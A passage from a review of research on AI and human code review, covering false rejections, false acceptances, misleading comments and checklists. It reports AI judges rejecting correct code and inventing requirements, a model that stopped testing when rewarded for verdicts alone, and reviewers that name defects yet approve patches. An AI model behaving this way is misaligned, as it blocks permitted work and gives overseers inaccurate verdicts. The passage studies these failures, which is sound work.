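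Deng and colleagues measured how often a model can back up a rejection. They gave Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, 1,525 faulty contest programs. Working without tools, it rejected about 87% of them, but it could supply an input that broke the program for only 17% of the easier programs and 11% of the harder ones. Finding such an input is harder than suspecting a fault, so the model may have been right about some faults it couldn't demonstrate. Still, a model that rejects most programs without being able to show why will also reject correct ones.

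Training on verdicts alone can encourage this. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for the right verdict, and 85% of the training programs were faulty. The model largely stopped testing, going from 4.9 tool uses per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on a separate set stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final version, a correct rejection alone earned 0.05 points, and an input that broke the program earned another 0.75.

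*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows more exactly where the reasoning fails. Models wrote tests from task descriptions, which required them to choose inputs and state the right output for each. Of 164 sets of tests by Qwen2.5-14B, 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution because they expected a wrong output. Chen and colleagues then replaced the wrong expected outputs with the reference solution's outputs, and the repaired tests still caught about 95% of the faulty programs. The model had therefore chosen good inputs but miscalculated the outputs, like the judge who tries −1, −2 on Program C and wrongly predicts a crash. The sets that still rejected the reference solution after the repair all added a requirement by expecting an error on inputs that the description never mentioned.

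Models sometimes test for a supposed bug in a part of the program that works. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a model-written test that only checks comparisons with an empty value, which the buggy program handles correctly.

Models seem to invent bugs less often than they reason incorrectly about the code. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether 14 models could tell if programs could violate given properties, such as memory safety. When the models reported violations that didn't exist, Claude Opus 4.7, which sorted the errors, attributed 49% of cases to faulty reasoning and 5% to a fabricated bug.

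A model can also be right to reject a program but diagnose the fault poorly. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program in Jin and Chen's study, its explanation matched the recorded type of fault in 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the collection. This measure is somewhat harsh, because it counts the reply about the digit counter as a mismatch for describing missing logic instead of a wrong value, even though the reply identifies 12 as the problem and explains that the loop should continue to 0.

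### Using the proposed fix as evidence

A false rejection does more damage when someone acts on it. Cihan and colleagues ran the suggested corrections and found that GPT-4o had turned about 10% of HumanEval's correct solutions into faulty programs, and Gemini 12%. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a milder version in a chain of models that write, review and revise code. The reviewer raised issues with 8 of 15 patches that already passed every test. Six of the issues were requests for more tests, which are reasonable but don't indicate a fault. The revising model broke one of the patches. In one example, which may involve the same patch, the reviewer asked only for tests, but the revising model also rewrote a correct rounding rule.

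Jin and Chen turn the unnecessary fix into a way of checking the rejection. Suppose a model rejects Program C and adds a second check for an empty list just before the division. Their filter runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. There are four possible results:

- If both programs pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to "yes".
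- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has damaged a working program, and the verdict also becomes "yes".
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and has the model judge again, up to twice.

The filter reduced the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Even with the filter, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 40.0% of the correct MBPP programs, down from 88.7%, and Claude wrongly rejected 27.2%, down from 61.2%. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model, because a few buggy programs passed the tests.

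Much of this gain depends on having the benchmark's tests. Every correct program passes them, so the tests alone would have accepted every correct program. The remaining false rejections must have come from other parts of the procedure, such as extra tests that expected the wrong output or replies without a usable fix. A team with equally good tests would have little need for a model to judge whether a program works.

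Comparing the original with the fix is useful even without trusted tests. If both give the same output on every input tried, the alleged fault made no difference on those inputs, and this is clear without knowing the right output. If the outputs differ, the comparison doesn't show which program is wrong, as Deng and colleagues point out.

### Rejections that may be defensible

Some false rejections may not be mistakes, because the task description leaves room for the objection, as the original averaging task does with Program B's crash. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may represent only one of several valid readings. Claude's results fit this explanation. With the shortest prompt, its rate of false rejection was more than twice as high on MBPP, where most descriptions are a single sentence, as on HumanEval, where they usually include examples.

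The reference answer can also depend on information missing from the task description. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports a task in which three models independently produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference answer. The reference had used a scale factor that the specification never defined.

But unclear descriptions can't explain why false rejections rise with a longer prompt, because GPT-4o judged the same programs against the same descriptions each time. Jin and Chen concede that asking for explanations and fixes may have led the model to read the task more strictly. A stricter reading would explain added requirements but not unsupported claims that a correct algorithm is wrong, which were more than three times as common.

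Models seem to add fewer requirements when descriptions are clearer. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, 33% of a model's checks failed correct code when it was told to "test the edges" without a list of rules, compared with 0% when the tests were based on listed rules. The comparison covered only three small tasks, such as converting numbers to Excel column names.

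### Newer models

Recent models reject far fewer correct programs, and they now rarely do so over imagined faults, though they still add requirements. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches for the web framework Django. The strongest, Opus 5.5, wrongly rejected only 2 of 35 correct patches at each level of effort. Across all models and settings there were 27 false rejections, and only one named a defect that doesn't occur. In 18, the reviewer found a real defect that the official fix shares, and in another 5 it found a real defect outside what the issue asked for. Fifteen of the 27 demanded more than the issue asked.

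Language models did this sorting and no person checked it, so the exact counts are uncertain. The reviewers could also run the code, unlike the models in Jin and Chen's study, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning. Of the reviews that rejected a patch, rightly or wrongly, 93% included a concrete input with its output or a command with its result.

Better reasoning seems to account for some of it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge short HumanEval programs by reading them. With reasoning switched on, the models scored 0.92 and 0.96 respectively on F1, which combines the share of correct programs that a judge accepts with the share of accepted programs that are correct. These scores mean that GPT-5.1 rejected at most about 15% of the correct programs and Opus at most about 8%.

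The same models did much worse at writing tests. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.1's tests accepted only 32% of the correct programs, and Opus's tests accepted 79%. A model that writes a test has to work out the right answer in advance, while a model that judges a finished program can see how the program handles an input. *VerifierBench* (2026) found false rejections in checkers that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. Depending on the model, 88% to 96% of these false rejections came from checkers that rejected every result for their task. One wrong requirement in a checker is enough to make it reject all the correct results.

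Over-rejection also depends on the material. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B judged programs that it had written itself. On BigCodeBench, a collection of more practical tasks, 40.2% of the programs passed the tests but the model accepted 71.7%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and faulty programs, was 58.3%. These figures are enough to work out both kinds of error. If *a* is the share of correct programs it accepted and *b* the share of faulty ones, then

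0.402*a* + 0.598*b* = 0.717

(*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = 0.583

which gives *a* = 0.82 and *b* = 0.65. The model wrongly rejected about 18% of the correct programs and wrongly accepted about 65% of the faulty ones. For its Java programs from another collection, the same calculation gives about 51% false rejections and 20% false acceptances.

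## How models accept wrong code: untried inputs, discounted findings and surface cues

The revised averaging task requires a result of zero when a list has no positive numbers. Program B still crashes on such a list, so it is now plainly wrong. A model judge might accept it because the judge never checks a list without positive numbers. It might report the crash but dismiss it as unimportant. Or it might rely on cues other than the code's behavior, such as a comment that reads "handles empty lists" or a resemblance to a solution from its training data.

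A model that detects a crash but still accepts the code needs clearer rules about what counts as a fault, not more inputs to try. Removing a code comment may help a model that accepted the code because of it.

### Ninety patches for Django

The Django study by Shen and colleagues, from November 2026, shows how often recent models accept wrong code even when they can run it. The study used 90 patches that coding agents had written to resolve real issues. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. A stricter set of tests, SWE-ABS, rejects 18.6% of the patches that pass those tests. Shen and colleagues picked many patches that pass the first set but fail the stricter one, because these are the ones a reviewer would have to catch. They then rechecked all the labels and changed 11, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

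Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from strongest to weakest) each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They had the issue text and the project's code with the patch applied. They could read files, run commands and write their own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the scoring tests. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that matters.

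| Model | Effort | False acceptance (55 wrong patches) | False rejection (35 correct patches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) |
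| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) |

Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. More effort helped every model. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium. Sonnet gained more from medium to high than from low to medium, and Haiku gained about equally from both increases. The difference between low and high effort is statistically significant for Opus and Haiku and narrowly misses significance for Sonnet. Only the Opus part followed a plan that Shen and colleagues had publicly registered in advance.

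Every review with no recorded reasoning ended in acceptance. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches this way, 12 correct and 6 wrong, and it ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews. The 12 count as right answers, so the low rate of false rejection at this setting is partly due to Opus accepting patches with hardly any review.

The acceptances don't seem to be random errors. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort and gave the same verdict on all of them. With so few repeats, the true share of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%, but running the same model again looks like a poor way to catch the faults it missed.

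A reviewer like this still raises the share of patches that are correct. If one patch in six is wrong, 83.3% are correct before review, and 90.9% of the patches that Opus accepts at medium effort would be correct.

### Defects that reviewers named and then passed

Across the nine combinations of model and effort, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch. Shen and colleagues had Claude models compare the written feedback in each review with the defect that made the patch wrong. The feedback named that defect in 111 reviews (38%) and described part of it in another 64. The Claude models also sorted the 290 reviews by level of concern. Of these, 163 raised a specific functional problem, 21 only hedged and 106 raised no concern.

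The reviewers also rejected wrong patches 205 times and named the defect in 146 of those reviews. In total, 257 reviews named the defect, and 111 of them (43%) accepted the patch anyway. Those 111 reviews failed at the last of the four steps, turning findings into a verdict.

At higher effort, Opus seems to improve mostly by noticing more defects, though it also rejects a slightly larger share of the patches whose defects it names. Of the 55 wrong patches, it named the defect in 23 at low effort and rejected 12 of those. At high effort, it named the defect in 36 and rejected 22 of those. Shen and colleagues caution that their data can't separate the two effects. A longer review also has more room to mention a defect.

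When a reviewer names a defect but still accepts the patch, someone who reads the whole review would learn about the defect, but an automated system that reads only "accept" would miss it. At high effort, Haiku named a defect in 16 of the 28 wrong patches it accepted.

### When is an accepted defect a missed edge case?

The main caveat is that the stricter tests come from the official fixes and may check behaviour that the issue never asked for. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each issue required what the failing test checked. Its verdict was yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32 and "unclear" for 14. The other 3 failed no test, but Shen and colleagues had relabelled them as wrong because each mishandles an input that the official fix handles.

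| Does the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Accepted by Opus, high effort | Accepted by Sonnet, high effort | Accepted by Haiku, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| No failing test | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When the issue clearly required the behaviour, the models at high effort accepted only one or two of the six wrong patches. Six patches are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that the models do much better on explicit requirements than they do overall. Without the 32 doubtful patches, Opus accepted 13 of the remaining 23 at low effort and 8 at high effort. The benefit of effort is then no longer statistically clear for any of the models, partly because so few patches remain. The sorting is also uncertain, because a single model did it after the reviews and no person checked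 it.

This makes "missed an edge case" an ambiguous description. A judge may notice that Program B crashes but accept it because the original task doesn't cover that case. That judge has found the edge case, and differs from anyone whose test expects zero only on what the task requires.

A judge has trouble with the edge case itself only if it never considered −1 and −2 or traced the code wrongly on them. Shen and colleagues did not determine whether, in the 111 reviews that named a defect, the reviewer let it pass because the issue didn't require the behaviour or because the reviewer misjudged the defect's importance. So the 45% doesn't measure how often Opus overlooks edge cases.

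### Reasons found in older models

Crupi and colleagues read a sample of false acceptances from eight models to find out why they happened. The models, of which GPT-4-turbo was the best, had judged Java and Python functions written by people and by the models themselves. Their scores are now out of date, but the reasons for their mistakes are still useful.

The most common reason, at 37%, was that the judge missed wrong behaviour. Crupi and colleagues give the example of code without a check for null, the value that stands for "nothing here", when the description explicitly asked for the check. Handling null was both an edge case and a stated requirement, like handling the list containing zero in the averaging task. In another 32% of cases, the judge lacked the information that a correct solution had to use particular code from elsewhere in the project. In 27%, the description was ambiguous,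 and Crupi and colleagues don't count these as real failures of the judge. Unclear requirements therefore inflated false acceptance here too, though apparently less than in the Django study.

They also tested whether the models recognised bugs in code the models had understood, by planting a small bug in each of 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. Each model rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. Yet in the main experiment, GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and 35% of the wrong Python ones.

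One likely explanation is that a planted bug stands out more than a genuine mistake by a person or model. Another is that the models had become more likely to reject code. When Crupi and colleagues rewrote the same functions without changing their behavior, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. A good part of the 88% may therefore come from a tendency to reject altered code, whether or not it contains a bug.

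Gu and colleagues call the plausible but wrong programs that models tend to accept "counterfeits". CodeJudgeBench, built by Jiang and colleagues, consists largely of such mistakes. Its problems come from programming contests, and strong models wrote both the correct and the wrong programs. In the 2025 version, judges had three tasks: picking the correct program, the correct repair and the correct test. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82.1% accuracy across the three, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models have since replaced both.

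Mistakes were harder to spot in programs written by stronger models. In one experiment, a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every wrong one among five attempts at the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but in only 42.5% when Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them. A preference for its own code can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 4 Sonnet showed a similar drop, from 73.5% to 44.3%. Better judges may not soon solve the problem, since the programs they judge are improving too.

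Jiang and colleagues also had ten models score the two programs in each pair separately, from one to five. The models gave both programs the same score in 37% to 60% of cases. When the scores are equal, the judge either accepts the wrong program or rejects the correct one, whatever the pass mark.

### Remembered fixes

A model may have seen the official fix for a public issue during training. To find out how often this happened, Shen and colleagues gave Opus the text of each issue, without any code, and asked it to write the official fix. Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not already appear in the issue. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced every such line.

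Opus accepted more wrong patches when it recalled the official fix in full than when it recalled only part of it, although one would expect recall to help, because the labels depend on how the fix behaves. With full recall, it accepted 79% of wrong patches at low effort, 64% at medium and 57% at high. With partial recall, it accepted 54%, 27% and 31%. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews where memory of the fix had apparently shaped its reasoning or verdict, and 46% in the other reviews.

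Shen and colleagues suggest that the reviewer may compare a patch with the fix it remembers and accept it if the two look alike, instead of checking the patch against the issue. A patch can resemble the right fix but lack one condition it needs. This would explain the pattern, but the evidence is only a correlation among 54 patches. The well-remembered issues may be harder to review. The agents that wrote the patches may also have remembered the fixes, which would make their remaining mistakes subtler. Opus also recalled different amounts on a second attempt, enough to move 7 of the 54 patches from one group to the other.

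### Comments, names and padding

Features of a program that have no effect on what it does can also sway a model judge. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong program per problem. They removed all comments, then made changes that left the programs' behaviour intact, such as inserting a comment or renaming the variables. The judges saw only the task and the code. These are the results for Python:

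| Change | GPT-4o: false acceptance | GPT-4o: false rejection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: false acceptance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% | 19.3% | 35.8% |
| Comment "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 39.2% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 36.8% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 29.0% | 20.4% | 13.2% | 46.8% |
| Comment misdescribing the task | 17.5% | 39.5% | 14.5% | 51.3% |
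| Variable names of 24 random letters | 44.6% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 27.0% |
| One unused function | 32.8% | 22.3% | 19.8% | 39.3% |

Adding the comment "correct code" raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 12 percentage points and Claude's by 15. Both models became stricter when the program was credited to a beginner, but crediting it to an expert made little difference. A comment that described a different task led them to reject many more correct programs, presumably because they compared the code with the comment instead of the actual task.

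People generally find meaningless names harder to read, yet random names made both models more lenient. Moon and colleagues suggest that models may take long names as a sign of sophistication. It is also possible that meaningful names make a fault easier to notice, and that a judge that can't follow the code tends to accept it. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, single-letter random names made the judge slightly stricter, while longer ones made it more lenient.

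Padding the code with unused functions had a similar effect when there was enough of it. One unused function had no consistent effect across models, but with eight, Gemini's false acceptances rose from 36.5% to 53.4% and its false rejections fell from 20.3% to 10.7%.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging the code reduced the effect of these changes but didn't remove it. With that prompt, adding the comment "correct code" raised the false acceptance rate from 30.3% to 37.0%.

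Ordinary comments are less clearly harmful. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to judge code without comments. When comments were added, the models' correctness scores fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. The team suspects that comments can make faulty code sound right. On CodeJudgeBench, however, removing comments lowered the average score of 12 judges from 70.3% to 69.3%, and only two of the judges did better without them. A comment explaining what a difficult line is for can help a judge understand the code, but it could also persuade the judge that the line works when it doesn't. Removing all comments therefore protects a judge from false claims but also takes away some useful information.

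Jiang and colleagues included tests of this kind in the 2026 version of CodeJudgeBench, and report that all 26 judges gave unstable verdicts when the order of the programs, the variable names or misleading comments changed. Small reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could outperform much larger models that don't, but their verdicts were also unstable.

Surface cues in the prompt can sway a judge just as cues in the code can. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the programs unchanged and added irrelevant or suggestive text to the prompt. A distracting addition reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. Hints favouring one answer raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

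*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible mechanism. The researchers asked 17 models to predict the output of programs, then altered the programs' structure or added misleading text. Performance fell by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. The models were relying on the text's description of the code. A judge that does the same with Program B might read "returns zero if no number is positive", predict an output of zero for −1 and −2, and count the failing input as evidence that the program works. The verdict alone would not show whether the judge had made this mistake or had never tried the input.

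### Why the same models also reject correct code

GPT-4o rejected almost three quarters of the correct programs in one of Jin and Chen's experiments, while Opus accepted nearly half of the wrong Django patches. Both results can be true, and not only because the models differ. A judge's errors depend both on how well it can tell correct programs from wrong ones and on how strongly it must suspect a fault before it objects.

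Suppose a judge rates how suspicious each program looks, from 0 to 10. If it rejects every program rated above 3, it will accept few wrong programs but reject many correct ones. Raising the threshold to 7 will make it accept many wrong programs and reject few correct ones, even though the ratings are the same. Balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally, helps distinguish a change in threshold from a change in ability.

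| Study | Judge and material | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | GPT-4o, HumanEval, verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% | 85.7% |
| Jin and Chen | GPT-4o, HumanEval, explanation and fix | 0% | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Moon and colleagues | GPT-4o, Python contest programs | 36.9% | 15.3% | 73.9% |
| Moon and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python contest programs | 19.3% | 35.8% | 72.5% |
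| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo, Java functions | 50% | 28% | 61% |
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo, Python functions | 35% | 54% | 55.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | Opus 5.5, Django patches, high effort | 45% | 6% | 74.4% |

The contest programs provide the clearest evidence for a threshold. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same programs from the same prompt with nearly equal balanced accuracy, but GPT-4o mostly erred by accepting wrong programs, while Claude mostly erred by rejecting correct ones. A study that used only one of them could have concluded that models are too lenient or too strict, depending on which it used.

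The prompt can change how readily a single model rejects code, as it did for GPT-4o in Jin and Chen's study. When Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases first, its false acceptances fell from 36.5% to 30.3%, but its false rejections rose from 20.3% to 36.2%. The prompt in the Django study instead pushed reviewers towards accepting code by telling them to report only unmet requirements and defects that matter.

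How often a model accepts wrong code also depends on the code it is judging. GPT-4o accepted only 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs but more than a third of the wrong contest programs. The wrong Django patches were even harder to recognise because they had all passed the project's original tests. GPT-4-turbo was lenient on Java and strict on Python with the same prompt, which may be due to the functions or the language.

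Tools seem to reduce false rejections more than false acceptances. Running the program can disprove an imagined fault, but the reviewer still has to choose which input to run and decide whether the result counts against the patch.

With more effort, Opus got better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, instead of just rejecting more of both. Between low and high effort, its false acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points while its false rejections stayed at 2 of 35. Haiku seems mostly to have become stricter between low and medium effort. It caught 8 more wrong patches but also rejected 5 more correct ones, and its balanced accuracy barely changed, from 58.1% to 58.2%.

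## How human reviewers overlook requirements and edge cases

Human reviewers can also go wrong at any of the four steps, and a label alone doesn't show which one. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give reviewers programs with known faults and count how many the reviewers find.

### Missing code and wrong code

If people tend to forget requirements, they should have particular trouble with code that isn't there. A reader may stumble over a wrong line, but nothing on the screen marks the place where a line is missing. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, distinguish faults of *omission*, where the programmer forgot to include something, from faults of *commission*, where existing code is wrong. Either kind can show up on ordinary inputs or only on unusual ones, as these faults in the revised averaging task do:

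| | Shows on many ordinary lists | Shows only on unusual lists |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Program A never picks out the positive numbers | Program B never checks whether any numbers are left |
| Commission | The condition is `n < 0` instead of `n > 0` | The condition is `n >= 0` instead of `n > 0` |

The experiment involved 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors. They examined four programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 10 faults of omission and 24 of commission. Many of the faults were genuine mistakes by the original programmers. Each participant used three methods, each on a different program:

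- In *code reading*, they worked out what each small part of the program does, combined the parts into an account of the whole and compared it with the specification. They didn't run the program.
- In *functional testing*, they chose inputs from the specification, including values at the boundaries, and checked the outputs against it.
- In *structural testing*, they chose inputs by looking at the code, aiming to run every statement. They saw the specification only afterwards, when they checked the outputs.

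| Method | Omission faults found | Commission faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 56% | 54% |
| Functional testing | 61% | 54% |
| Structural testing | 39% | 44% |

Readers found missing code about as often as wrong code. The two-point difference means little because individual results varied widely. Structural testing was the worst method for finding omissions, and 44% of the people using it found none in a program that had some. That makes sense because inputs chosen to run every existing statement may never reveal that one is missing.

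The specification seems to matter more than the kind of fault. Functional testers in this experiment worked with it throughout, and code readers followed a strict procedure that ended with comparing the code against it. Structural testers saw it only after choosing their inputs. A reviewer who skims the code and votes may never compare it with the specification, and could well miss more omissions than these code readers did.

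The experiment also provides some evidence that people can find edge cases in a short program with clear limits. One program, a set of routines for handling a short list of numbers, had seven faults. Three appeared only when the list had exactly one element, and two let the list grow beyond the specified five elements. The professionals found 5.2 of the seven faults on average, so they must have found at least about 3.2 of the five edge-case faults, even if every one of them found the other two. They found only 3.4 of the 12 faults in the longest program, which maintained a database of references, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to length.

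### Wrong outputs that nobody reported

Testers sometimes miss a fault even after running an input that exposes it. The testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, and the testers reported 70% of those. Out of 100 faults, they therefore reported about 48, missed 20 that were visible, and missed 32 that never appeared. In roughly four of every ten misses, the tester had run an input that exposed the fault.

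For example, a tester might run Program A on 4, 8, −3, see 3 and move on because 3 looks like a reasonable average. The records don't show whether the testers overlooked the wrong outputs or noticed them and judged them acceptable, as the Claude models did with some defects in the Django patches.

The professionals also thought they had found 75% of the faults when they had found 50%. Code readers judged their own results best, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of faults they had found. Functional testers' estimates did not correlate with their results. Seeing a series of plausible outputs may reassure people more than it should. That would be consistent with the study by Liu and colleagues, in which developers could run the programs and never reported low confidence.

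### What reviewers have in mind

Reviewers often look for problems that don't affect whether the program works. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews and found that 75% did not affect the software's visible behaviour. Fixing them made the code easier to understand or change. This is useful, but a reviewer thinking about structure and names may not be tracing how the program runs.

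In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two security faults in 160 lines of Java for registering users. In one, a database error caused the program to write the user's unencrypted password to a log file. In the other, the program protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm. Of 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, one (3%) found the password in the log and seven (21%) found the MD5 fault.

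Both faults came from code that was written rather than left out, so reviewers could read the lines that caused them. A reviewer who missed the password explained, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security." Others overlooked the line or didn't know enough to recognise the problem. The reviewer who found it worked at a bank whose staff received warnings about this kind of mistake.

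An earlier experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, is more relevant to edge cases. In it, 146 participants reviewed a Java change for managing employees' vacations. The change had two versions, and both failed to check some user input. One version pasted the input directly into a database query, which let an attacker alter the query. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a common textbook example. The other version accepted a negative quantity, which gave the user an unfair benefit.

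Of the 80 reviewers shown code with an SQL injection vulnerability, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 shown code with a missing check on the quantity (21%) found that fault. Both faults come from failing to validate input, but SQL injection leaves a familiar pattern in the code. To notice the missing quantity check, a reviewer has to think of negative numbers without a similar cue.

Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in a corner case. Of the 66 reviewers whose version lacked the quantity check, 37 (56%) found this bug, nearly three times as many as noticed the missing check. Braz and colleagues chose this bug because developers typically check for that kind, so habit may explain part of the difference.

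None of these experiments sorts its faults into broken requirements and missed edge cases, so they can't show which of the two people miss more often. They show that people miss both, and that neither category predicts detection very well. Whether a fault fits something the reviewer knows or is looking for seems to predict it better. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a study consistent with this, in which Huang and colleagues combined eye tracking with medical imaging and found that developers often rely on familiar patterns or recent experience when they assess unfamiliar code.

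This may also explain why a qualifier such as "positive" is easy to overlook. Averaging a list is a familiar pattern, and Program A fits it. If the task had been less common, the reviewer might have reread the description to check what the code was supposed to do.

### Memory, time and fatigue

A reviewer has to keep the requirement in mind while reading the code. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) found in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* that reviewers with more working memory were better at finding *delocalized* defects, which only become apparent when the reader combines separate parts of a program. A broken requirement is similar, because the reviewer has to compare the description with the code. The study didn't test that case, however, and a reviewer can reread a ten-word task in a few seconds. The problem would be more serious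 with several pages of requirements.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports evidence that people review larger and more complex changes less well. Reviewers also don't always try to understand everything in a change. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed experienced developers whose understanding of the changes they reviewed ranged from full to shallow.

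The evidence on whether spending more time helps reviewers find faults is mixed. In the password experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. But Basili and Selby found no relationship between the time people spent and the number of faults they found. Rereading the code won't help a reviewer find a missing check for negative quantities if they never think of that case.

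Reviewers may put less effort into the later parts of a review as they tire. One developer surveyed for *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) said that "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get". This developer preferred to read the main code carefully and be careless with the tests if they could not review both carefully.

### Prompts and checklists

Telling people what kind of fault to look for produced the largest improvement in these experiments. In the password experiment, Braz and colleagues told three groups to focus on security and also gave two of them a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some irrelevant to the code, and the other had seven, all relevant.

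| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the MD5 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction alone raised detection by about 40 percentage points for each fault. Neither checklist improved on it significantly, even though both contained questions about the two faults. Many reviewers evidently knew enough to find the faults once they looked for them. But more than half of each group still missed the password in the log, so inattention wasn't the only obstacle.

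A later warning helped less. After the vacation review, Braz and colleagues told the participants that the code contained an unspecified vulnerability and let them look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it (46%), but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the quantity check found it (13%). Eight people who never found the quantity check explained that they had mistaken the corner-case bug for the vulnerability.

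Seventy participants had missed the corner-case bug in the first review, and none of them reported it when they looked again after the warning. This isn't surprising, since they were searching for a security problem, but it shows that a second review doesn't necessarily recheck the code for every kind of fault.

Checklists give less consistent results when they cover ordinary bugs. For *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022), Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India to review one small change with three defects and two large ones with nine and ten defects. Some worked without help, some used an 18-item checklist, and some used a guided version that took them through the same questions class by class and method by method.

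Reviewers who used the guided checklist tended to find more defects in the small change. In one of the two large changes, those who used the ordinary checklist tended to find more defects, and to find them faster. Wurzel Gonçalves told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that the guided version restricts how people approach complex code. Overall, guidance was only weakly linked to performance. Participants found few defects with any of the methods. Most had little code review experience, and many had already worked more than eight hours that day.

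People who reported a higher mental load performed better, although the researchers had expected the checklists to help by reducing that load. Inexperienced reviewers who reported a low load may not have been trying very hard to understand the code. A checklist that makes reviewing feel easier therefore doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

These results suggest that reviewers might miss fewer requirements if a prompt asked them to go through the task description and point to the code that satisfies each part. For Program A, the reviewer would look for the code that handles "positive" and find none. Basili and Selby's readers did something similar when they compared their account of the program with the specification, but none of the checklist experiments tested such a prompt. It wouldn't help with requirements that the description leaves out, such as the check for a negative quantity.

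### Reading the tests first

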